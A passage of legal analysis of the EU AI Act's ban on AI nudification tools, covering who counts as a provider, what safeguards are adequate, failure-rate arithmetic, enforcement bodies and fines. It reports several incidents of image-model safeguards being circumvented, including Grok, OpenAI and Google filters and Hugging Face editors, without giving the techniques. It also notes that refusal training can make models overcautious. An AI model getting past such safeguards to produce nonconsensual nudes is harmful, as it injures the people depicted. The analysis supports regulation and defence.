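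The two camps are closer than this suggests. AlgorithmWatch also wanted developers to prevent the material in the underlying models, filter requests and keep testing their protections. And "all necessary measures" need not mean measures that never fail. The camps mainly disagree about alterations that are both easy and predictable. AlgorithmWatch's argument is weakest for these, because a developer who has seen 35,000 variants depicting real people can't call the next one unforeseeable. The argument is much stronger when a developer has removed the dangerous capability and a skilled team then restores it.

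On this point the adopted text is closer to AlgorithmWatch's position, because a significant technical modification by someone else breaks the link to the original system. But it also addresses the Greens' concern, since safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and providers must correct misuse they learn of. The article does not include the explicit rule AlgorithmWatch requested on third parties who remove safeguards.

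### One chain, from a base model to a picture

A hypothetical example shows how the rules fit together. A company in California publishes the parameters of a general image model. It removed nudity from the training images and offers no interface. A student in Kraków retrains the model to produce realistic nudes and uploads the new version to a sharing site, where it is free to download. A firm in Singapore downloads it, connects it to a website where users can upload photographs, and advertises to European users, with prices in euros, that the site can undress anyone. A man in Lyon uploads a photograph of a female colleague and gets back a fake nude of her.

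The California company is probably not in breach. It published a model, not a system, and even if a court considered the model a system, it could generate the nudes only after someone had retrained it. If the company had also run a public image generator that produced such pictures on request, the second route would apply to that generator, and the company would need adequate safeguards for it.

The student in Kraków did more than anyone else to make the picture possible, but is hard to classify under the Act because the uploaded file may not be an AI system and the student was not acting commercially. If the student had sold access to a ready-made tool, they would almost certainly be a provider. The sharing site is a host as long as it only stores the file.

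The firm in Singapore is most clearly in breach, by the first route, because it offers a system under its own name, directs it to the EU and advertises the prohibited use. This is so even though the firm did not train the model itself and the first pictures on its site are free.

The man in Lyon used the system for the purpose that the third route describes, but he did so privately, so the AI Act does not bind him. If he had made the same picture as an employee of a gossip website, the website would be a deployer and would breach the ban, even if it never published the picture.

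## What counts as reasonable and adequate safeguards

Under Article 5(1a), a provider whose general image system could foreseeably produce prohibited material needs "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. The article doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require any particular test or measure. Companies have to work out most of their obligations from Recital 12 of the amending regulation, which has more detail.

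### What the words require

Safeguards must be "reasonable" for the specific AI system. A dentist's program that shows patients how their teeth would look after whitening can crop every photograph to the mouth, and probably needs little else. A chatbot that edits any photograph on request needs much more. The recital does not mention the provider's size or budget. The regulation lets small companies use simpler paperwork but does not relax this requirement for them, so a three-person start-up with a powerful image editor can't use its size to justify weaker safeguards. The GDPR's rule on data security, by contrast, explicitly lets companies consider the cost of implementation. Cost could still matter under the AI Act, since a measure that no company could afford would hardly be reasonable.

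"Adequate" safeguards must both align with "state-of-the-art measures" and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. Copying the market leader's filter is therefore not enough if that filter doesn't work. An in-house filter that does fairly well in tests may also fall short if much better ones are in general use.

The recital doesn't define "state of the art", which could mean the best that any laboratory has achieved or what careful companies normally do. The first meaning would hold a small photo-editing firm to the same standard as Google's research department. The phrase "align with" suggests a looser standard, but a court could disagree.

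The reduction must also be sufficient "in each specific case". This more plausibly means each system or each kind of misuse than each request, because no test could show that every possible prompt is safe. On that reading, a provider could not use good results for still images to excuse an untested video feature.

The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital allows safeguards that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Under the *Nilsson* ruling a recital cannot override an article, so a strict authority might insist on prevention. But a car can be reliable even if it occasionally breaks down, and the recital can be read as explaining "reliably" in that sense. On that reading, one prohibited image would not prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

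The Court of Justice has taken a similar view of data security. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that a breach does not by itself show that an organisation's security was inappropriate. It also held that national courts must examine the actual measures and risks, and that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate.

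The AI Act is less clear about who has to prove what. Euronews wrote that all providers "must prove" that their systems meet the standard. The GDPR makes organisations demonstrate their compliance, but Article 5 of the AI Act has no equivalent rule, so an authority would normally have to prove the lack of safeguards. However, the word "demonstrably" in the recital suggests that the burden is on the provider. In practice, if an authority obtains a prohibited picture from a system, a provider without any test results will struggle to defend itself. A prudent provider will therefore test before release and after every change to the model, and keep the results.

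### The duty to correct misuse

Safeguards that were adequate at launch can stop being adequate. The recital covers "known" misuse as well as foreseeable misuse, and a weakness can become known through another company's product. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a technique that had made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok. After that report, the provider of a third chatbot could hardly call the same failure unforeseeable, even if nobody had yet tried the technique on its product.

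Not looking for misuse is a poor defence, even though the article refers to misuse that is "observed or reported". A company that keeps no records and has no complaints address will observe little misuse and receive few reports, but it would also have trouble showing that its safeguards work. The recital suggests that providers who keep control of their systems, for example through a website, could track and report misuse, as long as they comply with privacy law.

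Neither the article nor the recital sets a deadline for a correction or describes what it should include. Blocking only the exact wording that a complainant reported would probably not be adequate if a slight variation still worked. A serious correction would also involve testing similar requests, dealing with the accounts that exploited the weakness and checking whether the fix had broken anything else. Corrections must also be reasonable for the system, which is why the recital makes allowances for open-source releases.

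### Measures built into the model

Recital 12 lists measures that providers "could" use. None is compulsory, and providers may use others. The listed measures apply at different stages, starting before the model exists.

Data cleaning means removing unwanted pictures from a model's training data. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies is worse at generating them, and this limitation remains if someone downloads the model. But the datasets are far too large for people to check by hand, so developers rely on software, which misses some pictures. A model can also combine things it learned separately, and someone with the right skills can train a downloaded model on what its developer left out.

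Data cleaning lowers the quality of the images lawful users get. In 2022, Stability AI used a strict filter to remove nudity from the training pictures for version 2.0 of its model Stable Diffusion. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people. The company relaxed the filter in the next version, about two weeks later. Lower quality affects medical illustrators and art teachers more than most users, because they need accurate pictures of bodies.

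In refusal training, developers show a model many examples of requests that it should decline, until it declines similar ones. In a chatbot, this mainly affects the language model that reads the conversation and decides whether to make a picture. Refusal training can stop requests that no list of forbidden words would catch. But it only makes refusal more likely, so the model may refuse a request once and accept it the next time.

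Refusals also depend on which requests the developers thought to cover. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes the Guardian's tests of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Several removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits while refusing some requests to remove dresses. Hair is not an intimate part, so removing a headscarf is outside the ban, however humiliating it may be for the woman shown. The result suggests that the chatbots had learned a fairly narrow definition of undressing. Refusal training can also make a model too cautious, so that it refuses to make a breast-cancer leaflet or draw a Greek statue.

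### Checks on requests and pictures

The next measures apply each time someone uses the system. Safe prompt design covers the instructions the provider gives the model in advance and any changes the system makes to a user's request before passing it on. A system might add that everyone in the picture is fully clothed, or offer a menu of edits instead of a text box. This costs little and prevents many accidents, but models do not always follow instructions, especially when they conflict with the rest of the request. Safe prompt design can also annoy lawful users, who may not know why the picture differs from what they asked for.

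Runtime prompt guardrails are separate programs that check the request, and sometimes the uploaded photograph, before the model runs. They can block an obviously abusive request without using computing power to generate a picture. But they don't check the output, so they miss the nudes that harmless requests occasionally produce. They may also be weaker in languages for which their developers had few examples, which matters because the EU has 24 official languages. They are most likely to wrongly block people whose lawful work uses the same words as abuse, such as doctors, sex educators and people writing about sexual violence.

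Content classifiers, the main form of output control, check the finished image and can withhold it. They catch accidental nudity as well as deliberate misuse. A classifier can usually detect nudity, but it cannot determine whether the person shown consented. A provider that doesn't collect consent could block all nudity, or block it only when the user has uploaded a photograph or named a real person. The second policy allows more artistic uses, but it depends on the system recognising every relevant name and likeness.

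A filter that blocks prohibited requests can also block lawful ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests, of which one in 1,000 is an attempt to make prohibited material. Its filter stops 97% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It stops 970 prohibited pictures and lets 30 through, but it also refuses 9,990 lawful requests, or about ten for every prohibited picture it stops. The provider could choose a stricter setting to let fewer prohibited pictures through, but with the same classifier it would also refuse more lawful requests. A looser setting would have the opposite effect.

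### Limits on users and reports from outside

Usage restrictions limit who may use a system and for what. They include terms of use, age limits, compulsory accounts, daily quotas and disabling some features, such as editing photographs of people. Restrictions can be very effective when the software enforces them, but those that exist only in the terms of use depend on would-be abusers choosing to comply. Compulsory accounts also take away lawful users' anonymity, and a ban on editing photographs of people prevents harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture.

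Abuse detection looks for patterns across many requests. Ten refused attempts to undress the person in the same photograph are much stronger evidence of abuse than one, and the provider can suspend the account. The method fails when someone opens a new account or uses a service that requires none. It also requires the provider to keep records of what people ask for, including lawful but very private requests. Since some suspensions will inevitably be mistaken, a fair service needs someone to hear appeals.

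Notice and action means letting people report a picture or a weakness in a system, and then acting on the report. It can reveal failures that every automatic check missed. However, it works only after the harm, and the victim often doesn't know which system made the picture. The machine-readable marks that the AI Act now requires on artificial images may help if they identify the generator and survive copying. The main risk to lawful users is false reports, since they may lose pictures or accounts because someone dislikes them.

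Providers usually combine several of these measures, but multiplying their failure rates gives the combined rate only if the measures fail independently. Two filters that each miss 10% of attempts let 1% through together if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attempts. A guardrail and a refusal-trained model both analyze the request, so they may miss the same attempts. A classifier checks the image instead, which makes it a more useful second layer. Authorities should therefore ask for tests of the whole system as users encounter it, as well as of each filter.

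### What testers found in 2026

Some of the worst results came from tools with hardly any safeguards. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, tested the nine most used image editors on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported in July that seven of them produced a fake nude in response to a basic request. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the French media regulator.

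These editors run in Hugging Face Spaces, small web applications that members build and the site hosts. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited had any form of output moderation, according to jitendra.co's *Most Hugging Face image editors*, which relays a WIRED report. The site's written policy forbids sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent. AI Forensics objected that the platform did not enforce this policy through technical measures and left safeguards to individual developers, most of whom had none.

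Seven out of nine is a share of tools, and 3% is the share that had a particular kind of safeguard, so neither figure measures how often safeguards fail per attempt. Both still matter for the legal standard, because output classifiers are a well-known technique and recital 12 lists them. A provider whose editor undresses people on a plain request, without any such check, would find it very hard to call its safeguards state of the art.

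Phone apps have similar problems. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports on a study in which most of these apps could be used to make deepfake nudes. The researchers rated another 16 "partially safe" because they refused some attempts but not all. Eric Zeng of Georgetown University, who co-wrote the study, said the underlying models were not designed to avoid this use, and that neither the app developers nor Apple or Google took the necessary precautions.

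The "partially safe" apps are the harder legal cases. Refusing some attempts shows that a provider has thought about misuse, and a suitable filter may already exist. But if a user can get past the filter by trying again, it does not "reliably prevent" misuse. An authority would want to know how often each app refused and whether the successful attempts had anything in common.

Large companies have much stronger protections, but Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, reported in October that researchers had circumvented OpenAI's and Google's filters against nude images, and that newer models were said to be more vulnerable than older ones. If so, providers cannot assume that a better image model is also a safer one. A more capable model may follow unusual requests that an older one would have garbled, so a filter that was adequate for the old model may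 need replacing for the new one.

Mindgard's tests of Grok had similar results. According to Axios, the chatbot would create images of nude women with little or no instruction. The company's image tool had caused a scandal six months earlier.

Both findings need some care, because the ban does not cover nudes of invented adults, though a company's own rules may forbid them. A test that produces anonymous nudes shows that the nudity filter can fail, but not that the system would undress a real person in an uploaded photograph.

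### What a 3% failure rate means

If users make a million attempts to obtain prohibited pictures and a system fails to block 3% of them, it produces 30,000 prohibited pictures. According to the estimate quoted in the Minnesota case, Grok's tool made that many sexualised pictures in less than three hours. In the earlier example of a million ordinary requests, only 1,000 were attempts at misuse, so the same failure rate produced 30 prohibited pictures. A published rate of 3% is therefore of little use to an authority unless the company explains what it counted.

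The rate also doesn't account for repeated attempts by the same user. A user with a 3% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts, and a 95% chance in 100. Suppose 10,000 people each try 100 times, again making a million attempts. The table compares that situation with a service that has the same filter but closes an account after five refusals.

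| | No limit on attempts | Account closed after five refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per attempt | 3% | 3% |
| Users who get at least one prohibited picture | About 95% | About 14% |
| Prohibited pictures in total | About 30,000 | About 1,500 |

The second service produces about a twentieth as many prohibited pictures, although a test of its filter would give exactly the same result. (The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance and that nobody opens a second account. Real users would do somewhat better than the table suggests.)

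Small tests can also mislead. Three failures in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. A tester needs thousands of attempts, spread over different kinds of request, to tell a good system from a very good one.

A failure rate is useful evidence of whether safeguards "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output, but even with a precise rate, an authority also has to consider how harmful the failures are, what the system can do, how many people use it and how the provider responds. Failures that produce CSAM are worse than failures that produce a nude of an adult, and a provider that closes a gap within hours is in a better position than one that has a slightly lower failure rate but ignores complaints.

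### The dispute over a pass mark

The main objection to the standard is that companies can't know in advance whether they meet it. A provider whose filter fails once in 1,000 attempts cannot look up whether that is good enough, yet an authority may later decide it was not, and authorities in different countries may disagree. Legal penalties are supposed to rest on rules that people can foresee, but under this one engineers have to predict how a court will read "sufficiently". The problem predates the final text. In March, while the drafts were still changing, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) treated the Grok scandal as a test of existing EU law and warned that the proposed ban left difficulties unresolved.

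A vague standard can hurt victims as well as companies, because a provider with weak protections can argue that they were "reasonable" and outsiders may have no way to check. On the ban's first day, Mantzarlis (2026) noted in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nobody could verify the safeguards of the big nudification sites still online. A public pass mark would give a victim or journalist with test results something to compare them with, though it wouldn't open those systems to inspection.

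The case against a fixed mark is that it would soon be out of date. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated their spring disinformation tests on six image generators for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute. By October only one company had made real safety improvements, and the models had generally become more willing to produce fake election pictures. Companies may treat such pictures differently from nudes, but the tests still show that a spring result can be a poor guide to the same company's product in the autumn.

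A numerical limit would also encourage companies to aim only for that limit. If the law allowed a 1% failure rate on a published set of requests, providers could train their filters on that set and do much worse on other requests. Providers that already did better than 1% would have little legal reason to improve. And since the two services in the table have the same rate per attempt, a legal limit on that rate would not distinguish between them.

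Michael McNamara, Parliament's co-rapporteur, gave a more political answer, telling Euronews in May that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". Before the ban, companies had to work out their duties from a mixture of rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platforms. A vague duty aimed at the right problem may well be clearer than that mixture, but it may still not be clear enough to punish someone for getting it wrong.

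Some companies object to any compulsory safeguards. According to Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at AlgorithmWatch, they argue that such duties hold back technology, and politicians have a related fear that Europe will fall behind. Marsh wants civil society organisations, which have far less money than the companies, to resist this pressure and hold officials to their promises. The regulation partly addresses the companies' objection, because the duty begins only when they offer a system. The safeguards still cost money and slow down releases, and this will affect small firms more.

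The defenders are right that no single number should be fixed permanently, but regulators could still standardise how companies measure failures. They could specify, for instance, which kinds of request a test must include, how many attempts it needs and how soon a provider must repeat it after a model changes. Companies' results would then be comparable, and regulators could raise the expected level as techniques improve. Part of the test set would have to stay secret so that providers couldn't train on it.

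### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before points (ba) and (bb) existed. The Commission is still taking comments on its draft guidelines on the new bans, so the final version will appear at least five weeks after the compliance deadline. Until then, providers have only the regulation and a draft that may change. The final version will not be binding, but an authority would find it awkward to punish a company for following it.

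If makers of high-risk AI systems follow an official European technical standard, the AI Act presumes that they meet the requirements that standard covers. The Act has no such presumption for the prohibitions in Article 5. An outside audit or compliance with an industry code would be useful evidence, but neither would guarantee that a provider's safeguards count as adequate.

The guidelines would help most if they specified whether "state of the art" means the best available or the normal practice of careful companies, whether providers must test each language and each type of media, and roughly how quickly providers should correct a reported weakness. Examples of safeguards that the Commission considers inadequate would be nearly as useful as examples of good ones, and would date more slowly, since an image editor that undresses people on a plain request will still be inadequate in five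 years.

### What large providers have changed

The clearest changes at large companies followed public incidents rather than the December deadline. X introduced its restrictions on Grok in January, before the ban was law. Mindgard's results in July show that Grok's wider protections against sexual images were still weak. They do not prove that the January restrictions failed, because they concerned images of nude women in general, not edited photographs of real people.

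Researchers who found a weakness in ChatGPT alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the problem, but the block was easy to get around. After journalists contacted it, the company took further action and said it was continuing to add protections.

If this had happened after 2 December and involved prohibited material, the duty to correct reported misuse would have applied from the first message. An automated reply would not have met that duty, and a block that failed immediately probably would not have either. OpenAI could have cited its later measures, and an authority would then have had to decide how many weeks a company of its size and resources could reasonably take. For other large providers, the cheapest way to prepare may be to make sure someone reads the reports.

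## Which authorities enforce the ban

National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement of the ban. The default enforcer is a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks whether toys and phone chargers meet EU rules. But for many of the best-known systems, including Grok and ChatGPT, only the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, can act against the provider.

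National authorities enforce the ban against most small nudification websites, but the AI Office enforces it against the large providers. Article 75(1), as amended in July, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems. Although the article refers to supervising "obligations", the AI Office's powers also cover prohibitions, because Article 75c lets it impose the fines in Article 99(3), which deals only with breaches of Article 5. Some press accounts wrongly describe enforcement as purely national. For example, Köver wrote on the day the ban began that national authorities, not the Commission, supervise the prohibited practices, while the AI Office coordinates.

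In April 2026, before the amendment, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed national authorities as the enforcers of the prohibitions and the AI Office as the supervisor of general-purpose models. The new division of responsibilities took effect on 2 August, four months before the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

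### What the AI Office supervises alone

The AI Office is responsible for an AI system built on a general-purpose AI model if the same provider, or two companies in the same undertaking, developed both. A corporate group therefore can't change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another run the app.

It is also responsible for any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model. These services have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act.

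Systems built on a provider's own model have some exceptions, which stay with national authorities. They cover products with their own safety laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Few of these are likely to matter for intimate images. The most plausible is a medical device, such as a program that a model maker sells to hospitals to simulate a patient's body after surgery. (If an EU institution uses a prohibited system, the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible.)

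The AI Office's exclusive role covers providers, and covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's undertaking. Two authorities can therefore be responsible for a single picture. If a German gossip website used a model maker's chatbot to produce a fake nude of an actor, the AI Office would examine the chatbot's safeguards and the German authority would examine what the website did.

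Central supervision should give large providers one interpretation of "reasonable and adequate" instead of 27 national ones, and staff assessing a chatbot can draw on their colleagues' knowledge of the model behind it. But if the AI Office is slow or reluctant to act, no national authority can take over the case against the provider. Critics of the EU's data protection enforcement complained for years about a similar bottleneck, with cases against the largest technology companies piling up at the Irish regulator.

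### Four systems and their supervisors

| Case | Who supervises the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot built into a very large platform | AI Office | The system is part of a designated platform |
| A model maker's own image app | AI Office | One undertaking makes the general-purpose model and the app |
| A small app built on another firm's model | National authority | Different undertakings make the model and the app |
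| An anonymous website run from outside the EU | Usually a national authority | It probably uses someone else's model and is not a designated platform |

Grok comes under the AI Office for two reasons. xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and X, a designated platform, has built the chatbot into its service.

Which authority supervises a model maker's own app depends on whether the model counts as general-purpose. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model usually does if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, or generate images or video from text. A small model that can only undress people is not general-purpose, so a national authority supervises an app built on it, even if the same firm makes both. The AI Office therefore has no role in supervising some of the most plainly abusive products.

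The national authority usually still supervises a small app even if its operator has altered the model, since light retraining does not make the operator a model provider. Being available in Apple's or Google's store probably does not make the app "integrated into" a very large platform, although both stores are designated platforms. Otherwise the AI Office would have to supervise nearly every AI app on the market.

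Anonymous websites are the hardest case in practice. The AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint an EU representative only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so an authority may have no address to write to. The authority may also not know which model the site uses, and it would have to treat the case as a national one until it found out.

### When a national authority takes the case

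Each national authority supervises what people can obtain on its own market. For the prohibitions, the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority, which is the main regulator for a company with offices in several member states. In principle, 27 authorities could therefore investigate the same website, or they could all wait for another to start.

The EU's general regulation on product checks lets these authorities pursue evasive sellers by demanding information that helps establish who owns a website and by acquiring samples under a cover identity. An authority could test a nudification site, for example, by opening an account as an ordinary customer and uploading a photograph of a consenting colleague.

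Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act allow one authority's action against a system to lead to restrictions across the EU. If the provider does not correct a problem the authority has found, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system on its own market and notify the Commission and the other states. They normally have three months to object, but only 30 days if the case concerns an Article 5 prohibition. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If there is an objection, the Commission must settle the dispute within six months, or 60 days in an Article 5 case. A single well-staffed authority could therefore handle much of the enforcement work for the others, as long as they then impose their own restrictions.

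### From a complaint to a decision

Articles 75a to 75d set out how the AI Office handles a case, such as one in which a woman finds that someone has turned her photograph into a nude using an image app made by the same company as its underlying AI model.

She can complain directly to the AI Office without a lawyer. Under Article 85, anyone else with grounds to suspect an infringement could complain too. The AI Office can ask questions before it opens a formal investigation, either because of her complaint or on its own initiative. The new articles set no deadline for answering her.

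She could also go to the Spanish authority. It can't investigate the model maker, but it can ask the AI Office to do so through Spain's single point of contact, which represents the country in dealings under the Act. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions at issue, and give reasons for suspecting a breach. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't.

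Those four months cover only the decision to take up the case. The drafting is also inconsistent about how much evidence Spain needs. Article 75(2a) requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, while Article 75a(2) lets an authority send a request if it has "reason to suspect" one, so a careful authority will meet the stricter test.

**Investigation.** If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open an investigation and must notify the company. It can then ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a formal decision, but can challenge that decision in court.

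The AI Office can order the company to give it access to the system, explain how the system works, and keep documents and data. Keeping these records may matter most at the start, because logs of user requests could otherwise disappear before anyone examined them. The Office's powers to see training data and source code are less certain here, since the relevant paragraphs of Article 74 concern high-risk systems.

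Inspectors can enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They must tell the national authority beforehand, and if the company obstructs them, that authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't demand the AI Office's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. These powers are of limited use against a company whose engineers and servers are all in California. For such a company, the AI Office would rely mostly on remote inspections and written answers.

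**Commitments.** During the proceedings, the company can offer to fix the problem, for example by blocking edits to photographs of people until a better filter is ready. The AI Office can make the offer binding and end the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision was based on incomplete or false information.

This could protect people sooner than a long dispute about whether the old filter was adequate. But it closes the case without establishing that the company broke the law, so the woman in Seville would have no official finding to cite if she sued. The AI Office has to publish the commitments, so other providers would learn what one company promised, but not the minimum the law requires. Because the standard is so vague, the first few cases would be more useful to others if they ended in a reasoned decision on the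 safeguards.

Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can reply and see the file, except for confidential information, internal documents and the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities. The two sides negotiate the terms of access, and the AI Office sets them if they can't agree.

The AI Office then either closes the case or issues a decision that the company has not complied. It can order the company to make changes within a reasonable period, impose fines and, after notifying the national authorities concerned, take the system off the market. It must publish the decision with the company's name and any penalty.

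The articles set no time limit for the investigation as a whole. The only limit is a five-year limitation period, which for a continuing infringement starts when the infringement ends. So the law guarantees Spain a reply within four months, but a decision could take years.

**Court review.** The company can challenge the decision before the EU's courts in Luxembourg. These courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. Under the EU treaties, a challenge does not normally suspend a decision, so the company would have to make the ordered changes in the meantime unless the court granted interim relief.

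### Coordination with the Digital Services Act

A chatbot built into a very large platform is subject to both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act already requires the platform to assess the serious risks its service creates, reduce them and pay for independent audits. Under recital 32 of the amending regulation, these assessments, measures and audits are the "first point of entry" for judging the chatbot. The Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act can ask the AI Office for its opinion, including on whether an AI Act prohibition applies.

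This saves a platform from writing two reports about the same danger, but officials could spend months discussing a risk assessment while the chatbot keeps producing nudes. The recital partly guards against this delay by preserving the AI Office's power to investigate breaches of the AI Act after they occur. A good risk assessment therefore does not protect a platform whose safeguards prove inadequate.

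The rules restrict the sharing of evidence even within a single institution. Recital 32 allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) is stricter. It limits the use of information that the AI Office collects under that article to the purposes of the AI Act, and it does not mention the company's agreement.

A company under investigation has little reason to agree to its information being used in another case. If officials working on the Commission's open Digital Services Act case against X received an internal test showing that Grok undressed people, the AI Office could not just add it to its own file. It could still order xAI to hand over its test results, so the rule would probably delay the AI Office rather than deprive it of evidence. The officials might not have to ignore the test either. In *Asociación Española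 de Banca Privada* (1992), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use such information as evidence but did not have to suffer "acute amnesia", and could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case.

Under the recital, the authorities are also to exchange views regularly and take account of final penalties imposed on the same provider for the same conduct. Both laws may apply to a company, but its combined fines must be proportionate to what it did.

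### How ready the states were

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, sixteen months before the ban, but most missed the date. In April 2026 the European Commission listed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 states, and three of those designations awaited final adoption. The tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu, last updated on 17 June, rated the situation as clear in nine states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. On 6 August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its supervisor.

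The count of nine is now out of date. By 25 November, only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still lacked an authority, according to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), a press release about a letter from 81 members of the European Parliament. Those three countries have about 25 million residents, roughly one in 18 people in the EU.

Two Green members, Lena Schilling from Austria and Kim van Sparrentak from the Netherlands, initiated the letter, and members from the left, liberal and social democratic groups also signed. They asked the Commission to look for banned apps from the first day instead of waiting for complaints, and to bring infringement proceedings against the three states. They also wanted permanent funding for enforcement and victim support in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

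Grüne (2026) announced in September that 119 members of the European Parliament had signed an earlier letter asking for effective enforcement from 2 December. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, urged the states to enforce the ban when she opened the October session, and told members that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of them, mostly women (The Brussels Times, *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps*, 2026).

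Belgium is the furthest along of the three, judging by its government's announcements. Its telecoms regulator, the BIPT, will probably take the central role alongside several sector regulators, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Digital minister Vanessa Matz blamed the delay on the legal work of appointing so many bodies and said the government had set money aside. Parliament still has to pass the law and, as of 1 December, had not set a date for the vote. Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator has an AI service desk that helps people apply the Act, but the desk is not a market surveillance authority.

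The ban still applies in all three countries. The AI Office can act there against the providers it supervises, and a measure taken by another state's authority can in principle extend there. But an Austrian who finds a fake nude of herself made with a small app has no national AI authority to complain to, and nobody in Austria can enforce the AI Act against a local company that made the app.

A state without a single point of contact also can't start the four-month period, because national requests to the AI Office have to go through that contact. All 27 states have designated bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, but the amended Article 77 requires these bodies to request documents through the market surveillance authority. They can't do this in a state that has no such authority.

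The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that misses the deadline. The proceedings go through several rounds of letters before they reach the Court of Justice, so they are unlikely to put an authority in place faster than the Belgian parliament can.

### Staff and money

A member state can have an authority with too few investigators. In Germany, the EU's largest member state, the Bundesnetzagentur became the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office on 29 July (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Section 2 of the national law, the *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt), makes it responsible wherever the law does not name another authority. The agency also regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways.

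Köver, citing the newspaper Tagesspiegel, wrote that the agency had received more than 40 new posts for its tasks. Moraht (2026), in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported in August that the government planned no further posts for the agency's services and platforms division, despite all the new digital laws, and that the gap between its staff and its calculated need had become huge. These reports can both be true, since the first concerns posts already granted and the second concerns future ones. The new staff would also have to deal with the rest of the Act, from recruitment software to chatbots that fail to identify themselves, so they would not all work on intimate images.

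The Commission has a similar problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit is only part of the office, but it also has to examine the most advanced AI models. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

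The law requires adequate resources at both national and EU level but doesn't fix an amount. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires states to ensure that their authorities have enough permanent staff. The amended Article 64 requires adequate resources for the AI Office "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the sum to the annual budget negotiations. The AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its work on a case from a company that broke the rules, but only after finding a breach, so it has to pay for the investigators first. Any fines go into the EU's general budget.

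## Fines and other sanctions

The AI Act's heaviest fine is for companies that break a prohibition in Article 5. Under Article 99(3), it can reach €35 million or, for an undertaking, 7% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). A much more lenient rule applies to small companies, which include most nudification businesses.

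### How high a fine can go

The maximum fine is 7 per cent of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €35 million for companies with a lower turnover. The threshold is €500 million because 7 per cent of that is €35 million.

Article 99(6) caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) at the lower of the two figures. The EU counts a company as an SME if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For nearly all SMEs, the lower figure is the percentage.

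| Worldwide annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Which figure applies | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €700 million | The higher | €700 million |
| €1 billion | €70 million | The higher | €70 million |
| €100 million (not an SME) | €7 million | The higher | €35 million |
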